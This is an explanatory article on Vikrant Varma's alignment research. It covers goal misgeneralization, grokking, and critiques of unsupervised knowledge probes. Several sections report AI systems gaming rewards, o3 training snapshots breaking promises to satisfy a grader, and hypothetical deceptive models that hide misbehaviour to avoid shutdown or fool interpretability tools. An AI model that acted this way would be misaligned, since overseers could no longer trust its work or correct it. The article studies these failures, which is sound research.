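# Vikrant Varma's alignment research: from goal misgeneralization to reward hacking

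## Goal misgeneralization: correct feedback, wrong goal

Vikrant Varma is a research engineer who has worked on AI alignment at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intended. Between 2022 and 2025, Varma co-wrote papers on several alignment problems: how a well-trained system can end up with the wrong goal, why some neural networks learn a general rule long after memorising their training examples, how to find out what a network has computed internally, and how to train a system without teaching it to cheat. He did much of this work with Rohin Shah, who was on the same team.

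Varma came to alignment research from software engineering. In 2024 he told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he joined DeepMind around 2019 and was working on the alignment team about a year later, with no research experience. When Filan asked what his papers had in common, Varma said they were all "accessible as an engineer without much research experience", which had been one of his main criteria for picking them. For two or three years he was mostly learning, and looked for projects that interested his colleagues and that good, fast engineering would speed up. By the time of the interview he had become more interested in high-risk work that would matter if alignment turned out harder than the default plan assumes. He thought such work was more neglected, and that some of it may need years of research before any clear warning arrives.

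An early paper on safe reinforcement learning, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), used people's judgements to train agents in a simulated world, so that the agents would not have to encounter dangers to learn about them. The publication list *Vikrant Varma* has at least 12 papers from 2020 to 2025, and its latest preprint dates from April 2025.

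### Two ways to get the wrong goal

Designers of a modern AI system write a scoring function rather than writing a goal into the system directly. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters until its outputs score well. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment, and the score consists of rewards for its actions. The designers end up with a set of parameters that did well in the training situations, and they hope it will do well in others.

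Sometimes the score itself is flawed. Clark and Amodei (2016), in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, described a boat-racing agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. This is specification gaming, usually called reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The system did what its score rewarded, but the score poorly reflected what the designers wanted.

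*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), to which Shah and Varma contributed equally, studies systems that received correct feedback throughout training but competently pursued a different goal in a new situation. The paper distinguishes what the designers want, the score they write down, and the objective that best describes what the system then does. Specification gaming, or "outer" misalignment, is a gap between what the designers want and the score, while goal misgeneralization, or "inner" misalignment, is a gap between the score and the system's behaviour. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but underspecified, meaning that several different goals fit it equally well.

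Later in 2022, Varma and other members of the team published two posts, *Clarifying AI X-Risk* and *Threat Model Literature Review*, which sorted other researchers' accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe. In the account they settled on, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization together produce a system that seeks power its designers did not intend it to have.

### The definition, step by step

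A network can compute many functions, one for each setting of its parameters, and training searches among them for one that scores well on the training data. Two functions, f₁ and f₂, may both score well there but act differently in some new situation. The training data doesn't determine which of them training finds, so the result depends partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and partly on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes training favour one fitting solution over another.

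A small example in the paper's appendix makes the arithmetic visible. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that explain her past choices. Alice's true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant happens to find +1, −5 and +2, which amounts to believing that Alice enjoys expensive night flights. In one training example she picks the first of these three flights:

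| Flight on offer | Score with Alice's true weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, cost 7 (her choice) | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank her choice first. She also takes the only non-stop flight in the other training example, so a strong dislike of stops explains both choices, and the examples don't determine the signs of the other two weights. Given two non-stop flights, a cheap one during the day and an expensive one at night, the assistant books the wrong one with full confidence.

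So far this covers any failure to generalise, including a system that simply breaks. A failure counts as *goal* misgeneralization only if the system remains capable, which Shah and colleagues make precise with two further definitions. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with training it from scratch. Tuning can mean rewording its instructions or giving it a little extra training. The model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if an observer can view that behaviour, without any tuning, as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

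The 2022 paper's definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require the network to represent a goal or to want anything. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier described a narrower case, in which a trained model runs an internal search for ways to reach an explicit objective. Di Langosco and colleagues, who demonstrated goal misgeneralization in three game-like environments, had tied their definition to reinforcement learning. The 2022 definition drops both conditions, which makes it somewhat loose. Almost any behaviour fits some goal, so Varma and his co-authors require their examples to show near-optimal performance on a non-trivial task, though what counts as non-trivial remains a matter of judgement. They call their account of capability provisional.

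### The agent that followed its partner

The paper's best example comes from MEDAL-ADR, an agent that DeepMind researchers had trained to learn by watching others, not to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. A colleague, Ed Hughes, alerted the team to it. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world full of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in the right order, which is random and changes with each episode. It gets a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting an incorrect one.

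At the start of an episode the agent cannot know the correct order, and finding it by trial and error loses reward. During training, the world often contained an expert, a scripted bot that visits the spheres in the correct order. The expert dropped out at random partway through, so the agent had to remember the route. The agent learned to follow the expert and then continue the route alone. Its reward depended only on its own visits, not on following the expert, though training also included a side task of predicting the expert's position.

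Then the researchers swapped the expert for an "anti-expert", which always heads for an incorrect sphere, and stopped the partner from dropping out. The agent followed it anyway, skilfully avoiding obstacles but collecting penalty after penalty, and scored far lower than a policy of random moves. The agent receives its past reward as an input, so it could have behaved as intended by following the partner to the first spheres, registering the penalty, then abandoning the partner and exploring. But in training the partner had never been wrong, so "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes" had always led to the same behaviour.

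For comparison, the team also flipped the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a failure of capability, and it did little damage, because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent with intact skills and the wrong goal ended with a large negative reward. This difference is the paper's main reason for treating goal misgeneralization as a distinct problem within the wider study of robustness.

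### Shields, trees and "What's 6?"

Monster Gridworld is a constructed example that allows a cleaner experiment. An agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gets +1 reward for collecting an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. If the agent carries a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield, and the agent loses no reward. The agent therefore does best by collecting shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

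The team trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them on 200-step episodes. For each training length, they trained ten agents, discarded the best and the worst, and tested the remaining eight on 100 episodes each. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so training on short episodes does little to teach an agent the difference between "collect shields when there are monsters" and "collect shields". In the test, the agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting useless shields after the monsters had died, and collected fewer apples than those trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps had seen stretches without monsters, and their results were nearly identical to those of the 200-step group.

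The training data contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. The short-episode agents ate some apples in training and received rewards for them, and no agent ever received a reward for picking up a shield. But which goal an agent pursued made too little difference to its score. The 25-step agents ended up somewhere between pursuing the intended goal and only collecting shields.

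In a second gridworld, the agent itself caused the change in situation. It earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left, and it learned continuously with no resets. While it was still unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once competent, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and never recovered.

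The team also found an example in a language model, without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when it was given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Every sample dialogue contained questions, so the samples fit both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question first".

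The paper lists InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. The model gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store, although OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Perhaps its training questions were mostly innocent, and it learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they might well have preferred the harmful answer. In that case the feedback was wrong, and the example is one of specification gaming. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not, and the paper leaves the question open. The two failures are clearly distinct in theory, but identifying which one occurred in a real product requires knowing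 what feedback the model received.

### Remedies, and an admitted gap

The most direct remedy in the 2022 paper is to vary the training data so that it includes situations where the intended goal and the wrong one require different behavior. The team tested this on CoinRun, a platform game from Di Langosco and colleagues' work. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the end, and typically ignored a coin placed midway. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score, so it had been collecting coins by accident. When the team varied the coin's position within just the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to fetch it from anywhere. This remedy requires designers to think of the right variation in advance. That is easy for coin position, but few people would think to vary the absence of a pandemic or a world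 war, which is also constant in most training data.

Another option is for the system to maintain uncertainty by keeping many functions that fit the data and asking a person to decide when those functions disagree. The system may hardly ever act if it has to wait for all of them to agree, and if it averages them, its decisions depend heavily on the weights it gave them beforehand.

A third approach is to understand inductive biases better. The definition establishes only that either goal *could* emerge from training. Predicting which one will emerge, or making one more likely, requires a theory of which solutions training tends to produce. Varma's next project, on a phenomenon called grokking, was a study of these tendencies.

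The last two remedies target deception, which the authors expect to cause the worst cases. One very capable model might do its task as intended, while another pursues a different goal but understands that its designers will shut it down if it misbehaves. The two would act identically in training, so no score computed from their outputs could separate them. Interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, might let designers select models that give good answers for good reasons, though a model could also learn to fool the tools. Recursive evaluation uses other models to help judge a model's work, for instance by rewarding two models for exposing flaws in each other's actions. If one model "knows" it is misbehaving, a second with the same knowledge might expose it.

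Shah and colleagues concede that no combination of current techniques solves goal misgeneralization. They also acknowledge that their evidence shows it can happen but not how common it is, because they designed many of the examples to produce the failure. They call for systematic work, such as counting how many features held constant in training lead to a wrong goal when varied, or tracking how the failure changes with scale.

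### Where the question stands now

The most active work in 2026 concerns one wrong goal, the approval of the grader, which is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. The 2022 paper included a speculative story in which a coding system learns to pursue the human click on the "merge" button instead of useful code. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in real models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the designers want, a reward-seeker and a faithful model behave the same way, like f₁ and f₂.

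To get around this, they changed the model's beliefs. They took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. They then put both copies in a situation where finishing a coding task meant breaking an explicit promise. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. On 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence also tended to grow over the run, while the contrast between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little.

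This is about as close as anyone has come to the kind of measurement the 2022 paper called for, since it follows a wrong goal through a real training run. But OpenAI had given these snapshots no safety training, so the figures don't measure o3 as released. The effect also may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this type of training, and did not find it. That was a course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it does count against assuming that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

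Reward-seeking undermines varied training data as a remedy. Moving the coin works because it creates situations in which running to the right scores badly. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that guesses its grader correctly scores well in every situation the designers add, so training has nothing to penalise.

More variety might even make matters worse. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is such a strategy, because working out what the grader will reward helps in every environment. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that even if reward-seeking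 starts out very rare, enough variety lets it dominate by the end of training.

However, a trait can spread only if some of the available actions already show it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a second trait that was correlated with quality also spread. The trait declined when the experimenters reversed the correlation, and it could not spread when no available action showed it. Reward-seeking has met this condition in models that already reason about their graders.

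So varied training seems to be a good way to correct wrong goals that some training situation can expose, but it may not help when the model's goal is to score well. The argument that variety backfires is still based mostly on theory and toy models.

Other recent work changes what the training teaches rather than how many situations it covers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of alignment training on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training directly on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but did not improve results on separate audits, much as one would expect from the 2022 paper. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much further, and cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped,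 as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. OpenAI also reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved behaviour well outside the training conversations, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

These results are encouraging, and they bear on biasing training towards the intended goal, the remedy that the 2022 paper could say least about. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to please graders would also do well on many alignment tests. A good score on an unfamiliar test is better evidence than one on a familiar test, but it still does not establish which goal the model has learned.

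## Grokking: why a network stops memorising

The 2022 paper called for a better understanding of which solution training finds when several fit the data. Grokking is an unusually clear example, because the network first learns one solution that fits its training data and much later replaces it with another.

The main example in Varma's work on grokking is addition modulo 113. Sums wrap round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Experimenters train a small network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 38 follows 37. It can fit its training data by storing every answer, or by finding a rule that also works for questions it has never seen.

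Researchers at OpenAI noticed in 2021 that a network may memorise answers first and learn the rule much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda et al., 2022) describes a network that learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible equations. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps (adjustments of its parameters). It barely improved on the other equations until step 100,000, and took about a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Smaller training sets made the wait much longer. On another task, with about 25–30% of the equations in the training set, removing 1% of the training data increased the typical wait by 40–50%.

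### Why study a puzzle about toy networks

Varma gave Filan two reasons why an alignment researcher might have cared about grokking in 2021. One was that it resembled a scenario that worries the field, in which a system behaves normally, suddenly understands something, and then acts very differently. Varma called this resemblance superficial. He was drawn in by the second reason, which was that grokking was confusing and explaining it might reveal "what kinds of programs we expect deep learning to find".

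Varma called this kind of work the science of deep learning, meaning the study of what a given training process and dataset tend to produce. He contrasted it with mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers reverse-engineer one particular network and identify its circuits, the parts of its computation that each carry out one method of solving a task. He admitted that the distinction was simplified, and said that many of his opinions on the subject came from talking to Shah. He thought companies neglected such research because it is hard to justify while it isn't improving a large model. He was also unsure whether publishing it was wise, since the same insights might make AI systems more powerful.

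### Two circuits in competition

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the switch to a difference in cost between two circuits. For each question, the network computes a number called a logit for every possible answer, and the answer with the highest logit wins. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss, which has two parts:

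loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

The prediction error shrinks as the correct answer's logit rises further above the others. A network that already gets every training question right can still reduce the error by scaling up all its logits, which makes it more confident in the same answers. Larger logits usually require larger parameters, but weight decay penalises the parameter norm, which measures the parameters' overall size, and α sets the strength of this penalty.

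Suppose two circuits both fit every training example, but one is more *efficient*, meaning it produces equally large logits with a smaller norm. Moving norm from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one reduces the loss without changing the network's answer on any training example, so the network can keep changing long after its training accuracy reaches 100%.

On this theory, grokking requires three ingredients:

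1. The network can form a memorising circuit, which fails on new questions, and a generalising circuit, which handles them.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. Training builds the generalising circuit more slowly.

The memorising circuit forms first and gives perfect training accuracy. The generalising circuit then grows and gradually takes over.

The team used a simulation to check that these ingredients are sufficient. Two fixed lookup tables represented the circuits, and training adjusted only how strongly each table contributed. To produce equal logits, the memorising table needed a norm of 2 and the generalising table a norm of 1. The simulation reproduced the delayed drop in test error. Test error never fell when the team raised the generalising table's norm to 4, and it fell immediately when both tables could grow equally fast.

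The final mixture depends on how quickly logits grow with the norm. In the simulation they grew as the norm to the power 1.2, and for that rate the paper's formula makes the generalising table eight times as strong as the memorising one. If they had grown as the square of the norm or faster, the generalising table would have replaced the memorising one completely.

### Why more data favours the rule

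Nanda and colleagues had earlier worked out how networks solve modular addition after grokking. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and gives the highest logit to the answer that matches the total. It does this at several rotation speeds, which separates the right answer from near misses. The method works for every pair of numbers, so the circuit doesn't have to change when the training set grows. A memorising circuit has to store each additional answer, which requires a larger norm.

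With only a handful of examples, memorising them should require a smaller norm than learning the rule. If the norm needed for memorising rises with every example and the norm needed for the rule stays flat, the two must cross at some *critical dataset size*, provided that the task has enough possible questions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that logits of a given size require a norm of 20 from the generalising circuit, and a norm of 1 per 50 examples from the memorising circuit. The penalty below is half the squared norm, before multiplying by α.

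| Training examples | Memorising: norm (penalty) | Generalising: norm (penalty) | Cheaper circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 (50) | 20 (200) | Memorising |
| 1,000 | 20 (200) | 20 (200) | Equal |
| 3,000 | 60 (1,800) | 20 (200) | Generalising |

Doubling α doubles every penalty in the table but leaves the crossover at 1,000. The theory therefore predicts that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as that strength is above zero.

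### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on small, single-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They first measured the norm each circuit needed to produce logits of a given size. To get networks that only memorised, they trained on random answers, which follow no rule. To get networks that only generalised, they trained on large datasets and checked that the circle method accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. The memorising networks needed a larger norm when the dataset was larger, while the generalising networks needed the same norm at every dataset size. The norm needed also varied considerably with the networks' random starting values.

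Two further predictions concerned *ungrokking*, a new phenomenon in which a network that has already found the rule should lose it if training continues on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorising becomes more efficient. Test accuracy should drop sharply around the critical size, and the strength of weight decay should not affect where the drop occurs. The team trained networks on the full dataset and then continued on small subsets of it. Test accuracy went from near perfect to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The team also found ungrokking on other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks, and in most of them the drop again did not depend on weight decay.

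The remaining prediction was less firm. Near the critical size, the network might end up with one circuit or a mixture of both, and a mixture would produce *semi-grokking*, a delayed rise to middling test accuracy. This was hard to observe because training is extremely slow with so little data and the critical size varies with the network's starting values. The team ran 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end, one of which reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data and then generalised fully. The team guesses that many of the semi-grokked networks would have done the same with more training, so the semi-grokking results are weaker evidence for a stable mixture than the ungrokking results are for a crossover.

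### What ungrokking adds, and where the theory is thin

Reviewers asked how ungrokking differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which networks lose old skills when they train on something new. In ungrokking, the experimenters only remove examples and add no new ones. The theory also predicts that ungrokking has a sharp threshold, whereas catastrophic forgetting might be gradual, and that the strength of weight decay should not affect how much the network finally forgets.

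Ungrokking also counts against some rival explanations. One is that a network groks once it finds the right internal representation of the numbers. But a grokked network already has that representation, so something else must explain why it loses it. Another explanation is that training moves randomly among solutions until it reaches the general one, but this doesn't explain why the network would leave that solution when the dataset shrinks.

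Varma acknowledged gaps in the theory. It treats the circuits as independent until their logits are added together, which he called "completely unrealistic". In real networks, the two circuits share many parameters. The simplified theory also implies that test accuracy jumps straight from 0% to 100%, whereas real networks pass through intermediate values because the general rule is more confident on some questions than on others.

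The theory also doesn't give a number for the critical size, and the paper describes the concept as oversimplified. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with about 2,000 examples, while ungrokked networks kept that accuracy with 800–1,000. The outcome therefore depends on a network's history as well as on which circuit is more efficient.

The slow start of the generalising circuit is an assumption. Varma's favoured explanation, taken from a post by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris, is that the rule has several parts that are useful only together, so training strengthens each part only slightly while the others are weak. A network can memorise answers one at a time. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, have since measured the speeds of generalising and memorising separately, by timing networks on modular division and on random answers containing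 the same amount of information. Small networks generalised without delay, even when they had room to memorise everything. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising, though with a systematic offset. This supports the speed ingredient but doesn't explain why the rule takes as long to learn as it does.

### Grokking without weight decay

The most serious objection comes from the original discovery of grokking, where Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) argues that weight decay is neither necessary nor sufficient. On that account, a network first fits its data while its internal features barely change, and generalises later when it starts to learn new features, a transition that weight decay only speeds up.

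Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, offer a different reason for the delay. Once every training answer is right, the network can most easily reduce its error by scaling up its logits, without learning anything new. Without weight decay, the correct logit can grow so large that rounding removes the others from the calculation. The measured error then becomes exactly zero, and learning stops. When the team used a more stable calculation to turn logits into probabilities, the networks grokked without weight decay while their norms rose. A separate change, removing the scaling from each update, made the networks generalise quickly.

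These experiments show that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm. Varma and colleagues had already conceded that their explanation was incomplete, and suggested that training has other biases towards efficient circuits, which add to the effect of weight decay. This is plausible, since *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also attributes grokking without weight decay to a bias of the training algorithm. It notes that such grokking occurs in tasks with discrete answers but is not known to occur in tasks that require predicting a continuous quantity. But until someone measures the other biases, the suggestion mainly makes the theory harder to refute.

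Networks that have grokked can lose their test accuracy after very long training, even on the *original* dataset. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found this after continuing for about 10 million steps without weight decay. The efficiency theory doesn't cover this case. Adding weight decay reduced the collapse in their image-recognition network, which suggests that it helps to preserve a general solution.

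Where weight decay is present, newer work has made the theory more quantitative. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a formula for the wait between memorising and generalising:

delay ∝ log(memorising norm² / generalising norm²) / (learning rate × weight decay)

For simple gradient descent, halving the weight decay should double the delay. Across 293 runs, the delay closely followed the predicted pattern, and on a task where the memorising solution had the *smaller* norm, none of 15 runs showed any delay. These measurements are more convincing than the proof, which relies on an approximation that strictly requires much wider networks than those in the experiments.

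The critical dataset size has proved harder to test. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) put it at about 25% of the possible questions, and found that networks trained from scratch on 20% failed to grok even after 30,000 iterations. When a network that had already grokked on one modulus served as a teacher, a new network learned another modulus with that same 20%, even without weight decay. The paper presents this as grokking below the critical dataset size. But one of the DeepMind networks reached full test accuracy with 12% of the questions, after about 18 million passes through the data. The 25% threshold may therefore largely reflect how long Singh and colleagues trained their networks. If so, 20% was still above the size below which memorising is more efficient, and the teacher only made grokking faster.

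The theory still explains why small networks with weight decay move from memorising to generalising, and why they go back when the data shrinks. It is not a complete theory of grokking, because it explains neither the slow start nor the cases without weight decay. The programs that training finds also differ in more than whether they memorise or generalise. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules, the procedures that turn errors into parameter changes, and finds that the size of the grokked circuit varies with the learning rule but hardly at all with the random starting values.

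### From toy tasks to language models

Varma and colleagues did not expect sharp grokking in realistic systems. Modular addition has an inefficient solution that the network learns quickly and an efficient one that it learns slowly, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these vary widely in learning speed and efficiency, so its progress should look smoother.

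The closest evidence from a large model fits that expectation. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten snapshots from the training of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The error on particular groups of training texts levelled off at different times, and performance on related test questions improved later, so the model did not generalise at a single moment. Li, Fan and Zhou call this "local grokking", but they had to adapt the definition of grokking because the model saw most texts only about once and the tests differed from the training task. They tracked how the model routed texts through its internal components and did not compare the norms of competing circuits. The study therefore offers some evidence of delayed generalisation in a large language model, but circuit efficiency still seems to be untested there.

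In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking hardly matters in practice, and that explaining it is worthwhile only if the explanation improves broader theories of deep learning. Varma set himself a similar standard. In the 2023 paper, he and his colleagues propose one wider use for their explanation. Another team had found that small transformers lose their ability to learn from examples in their input during long training unless weight decay is used, and Varma and colleagues suggest that this ability comes from a more efficient circuit. In 2024 Varma also described a more precise test that he had not had time to run, which would use the measured efficiency of memorising and generalising to predict the gap between training and test performance at any dataset size.

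## Reading a model's internals: knowledge probes and sparse autoencoders

A network that has memorised its training data and one that has grokked the underlying rule give the same answers to the training questions but compute them differently. Varma's next projects tried to read the internal computations of language models.

In his interview with Filan, Varma explained the motivation with the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. Suppose a burglar tampers with the camera that watches your house. A very capable model may detect the tampering, but it will still predict a normal-looking frame, because that is what the camera will show. People who see only the prediction won't learn about the break-in. The model's information about the tampering is latent knowledge, meaning something it has worked out internally, whether or not it appears in the output. With access to this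 knowledge, people could give better feedback in training and notice when a model's statements contradict it.

The obvious approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) whether a statement is true. But a probe trained on human labels may learn what people believe, or what they think the model believes. If the model knows more than its supervisors, nobody can supply the right labels.

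### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022 Collin Burns and three colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs almost no labels. CCS relies on beliefs being consistent, so that if a statement has probability 0.9, its negation should have probability 0.1. In a post on how CCS fits into a broader alignment scheme, Burns (2022) argued that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and might eventually recover superhuman beliefs.

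CCS turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes", and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". The experimenters record the model's activations on both texts. The most obvious difference between the texts is the last word, so they normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation and divide by their standard deviation, then do the same for "No". They hope the main difference left is whether the answer is correct.

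A linear probe then takes a weighted sum of the normalised activations and squeezes it into a probability p between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights that minimise this loss, added up over all pairs:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add to one. The second penalises unconfident answers, since a probe could otherwise satisfy the first term by answering 0.5 every time. The answer to a question is "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", so the experimenters choose the reading that is more accurate on labelled data.

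### Why any yes/no feature fits

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can minimize this loss without detecting knowledge. Questions can be sorted into two groups in any way, such as by whether they contain an even number of letters. A probe that gives 1 and 0 to the pairs in one group, and 0 and 1 to the pairs in the other, has a loss of zero.

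Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the values in between. It shows that the probe's answer to any question can flip without changing the loss:

| Probe's answer | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| No (flipped) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Flipping the right selection of questions turns a probe for truth into a probe for anything else, at the same loss. (For pairs that don't add up to one, this requires a small correction to the original loss, which rewarded confidence near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues used the corrected loss throughout.)

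This is underspecification, as in goal misgeneralization. The theorems prove only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. So whether CCS finds knowledge depends on inductive bias, including the choice of model, prompt and training algorithm.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To find out what CCS learns in practice, the team tested it on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and on two 11-billion-parameter versions of Google's T5, one tuned to follow instructions. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. They also tried two standard methods that don't need labels: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data varies most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

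In one experiment, the model read film reviews, and the methods had to tell positive reviews from negative ones. All three methods did well with Chinchilla on ordinary prompts. The team then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means now sorted the prompts by their last word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

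Such a probe can still work after normalisation, even though both texts in a pair end in the same word, because the model's activations also reflect *combinations* of the added word and the label. Subtracting averages doesn't remove these combinations. A probe can give one answer to "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and the opposite answer to the other two combinations. Varma told Filan that he didn't know what the model was computing, but that a fairly weak model without instruction training is easily distracted by a random word. The added words affected the instruction-tuned T5 less, and on a topic-classification dataset the methods often still found the right answer with Chinchilla.

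Real data rarely contains random words like "banana", so the team next inserted an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and then gave a randomly chosen verdict from her on each one. The probes accurately predicted Alice's verdict but failed to predict the sentiment of the review itself. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and the plain T5, while the instruction-tuned T5 showed a similarly clear effect only after several repetitions.

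In a subtler version, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question, but the examples in the prompt showed that she dislikes capitalism and always gives a wrong answer when the topic is a company. With Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answer about companies while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. PCA and k-means mostly kept to the correct topic, and the instruction-tuned T5 did well with or without the hint.

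The last test added no distractor and used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Chinchilla's probes did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally. Adding a fictional professor who follows that instruction had a similar effect. If the probes were detecting the model's knowledge, these changes to the prompt should not matter. The effect was less systematic on the two T5 models.

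### What the critique established

The experiments show clearly that CCS tends to find the most prominent feature, but not that it finds other people's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the Alice probes may not track her belief at all, but only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her verdict matches the one at the end of the prompt. Varma suggested to Filan that the probe might instead have simply been learning which word the model would produce next.

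The distinction matters because the team's broader argument depends on simulated beliefs. To predict what many different people will write, a powerful model needs to represent what they think. Those beliefs also obey the laws of probability, so adding more consistency rules would not separate the model's own knowledge from its representation of someone else's. Burns had suggested that so few features would pass the test that people could check them one by one, but the team expected very many to pass. They had looked for a case where CCS clearly recovered a political group's mistaken beliefs, but got only inconsistent, inaccurate probes. Most of the team still gave their hypothesis a probability of 90–95%, and one member gave it 75%.

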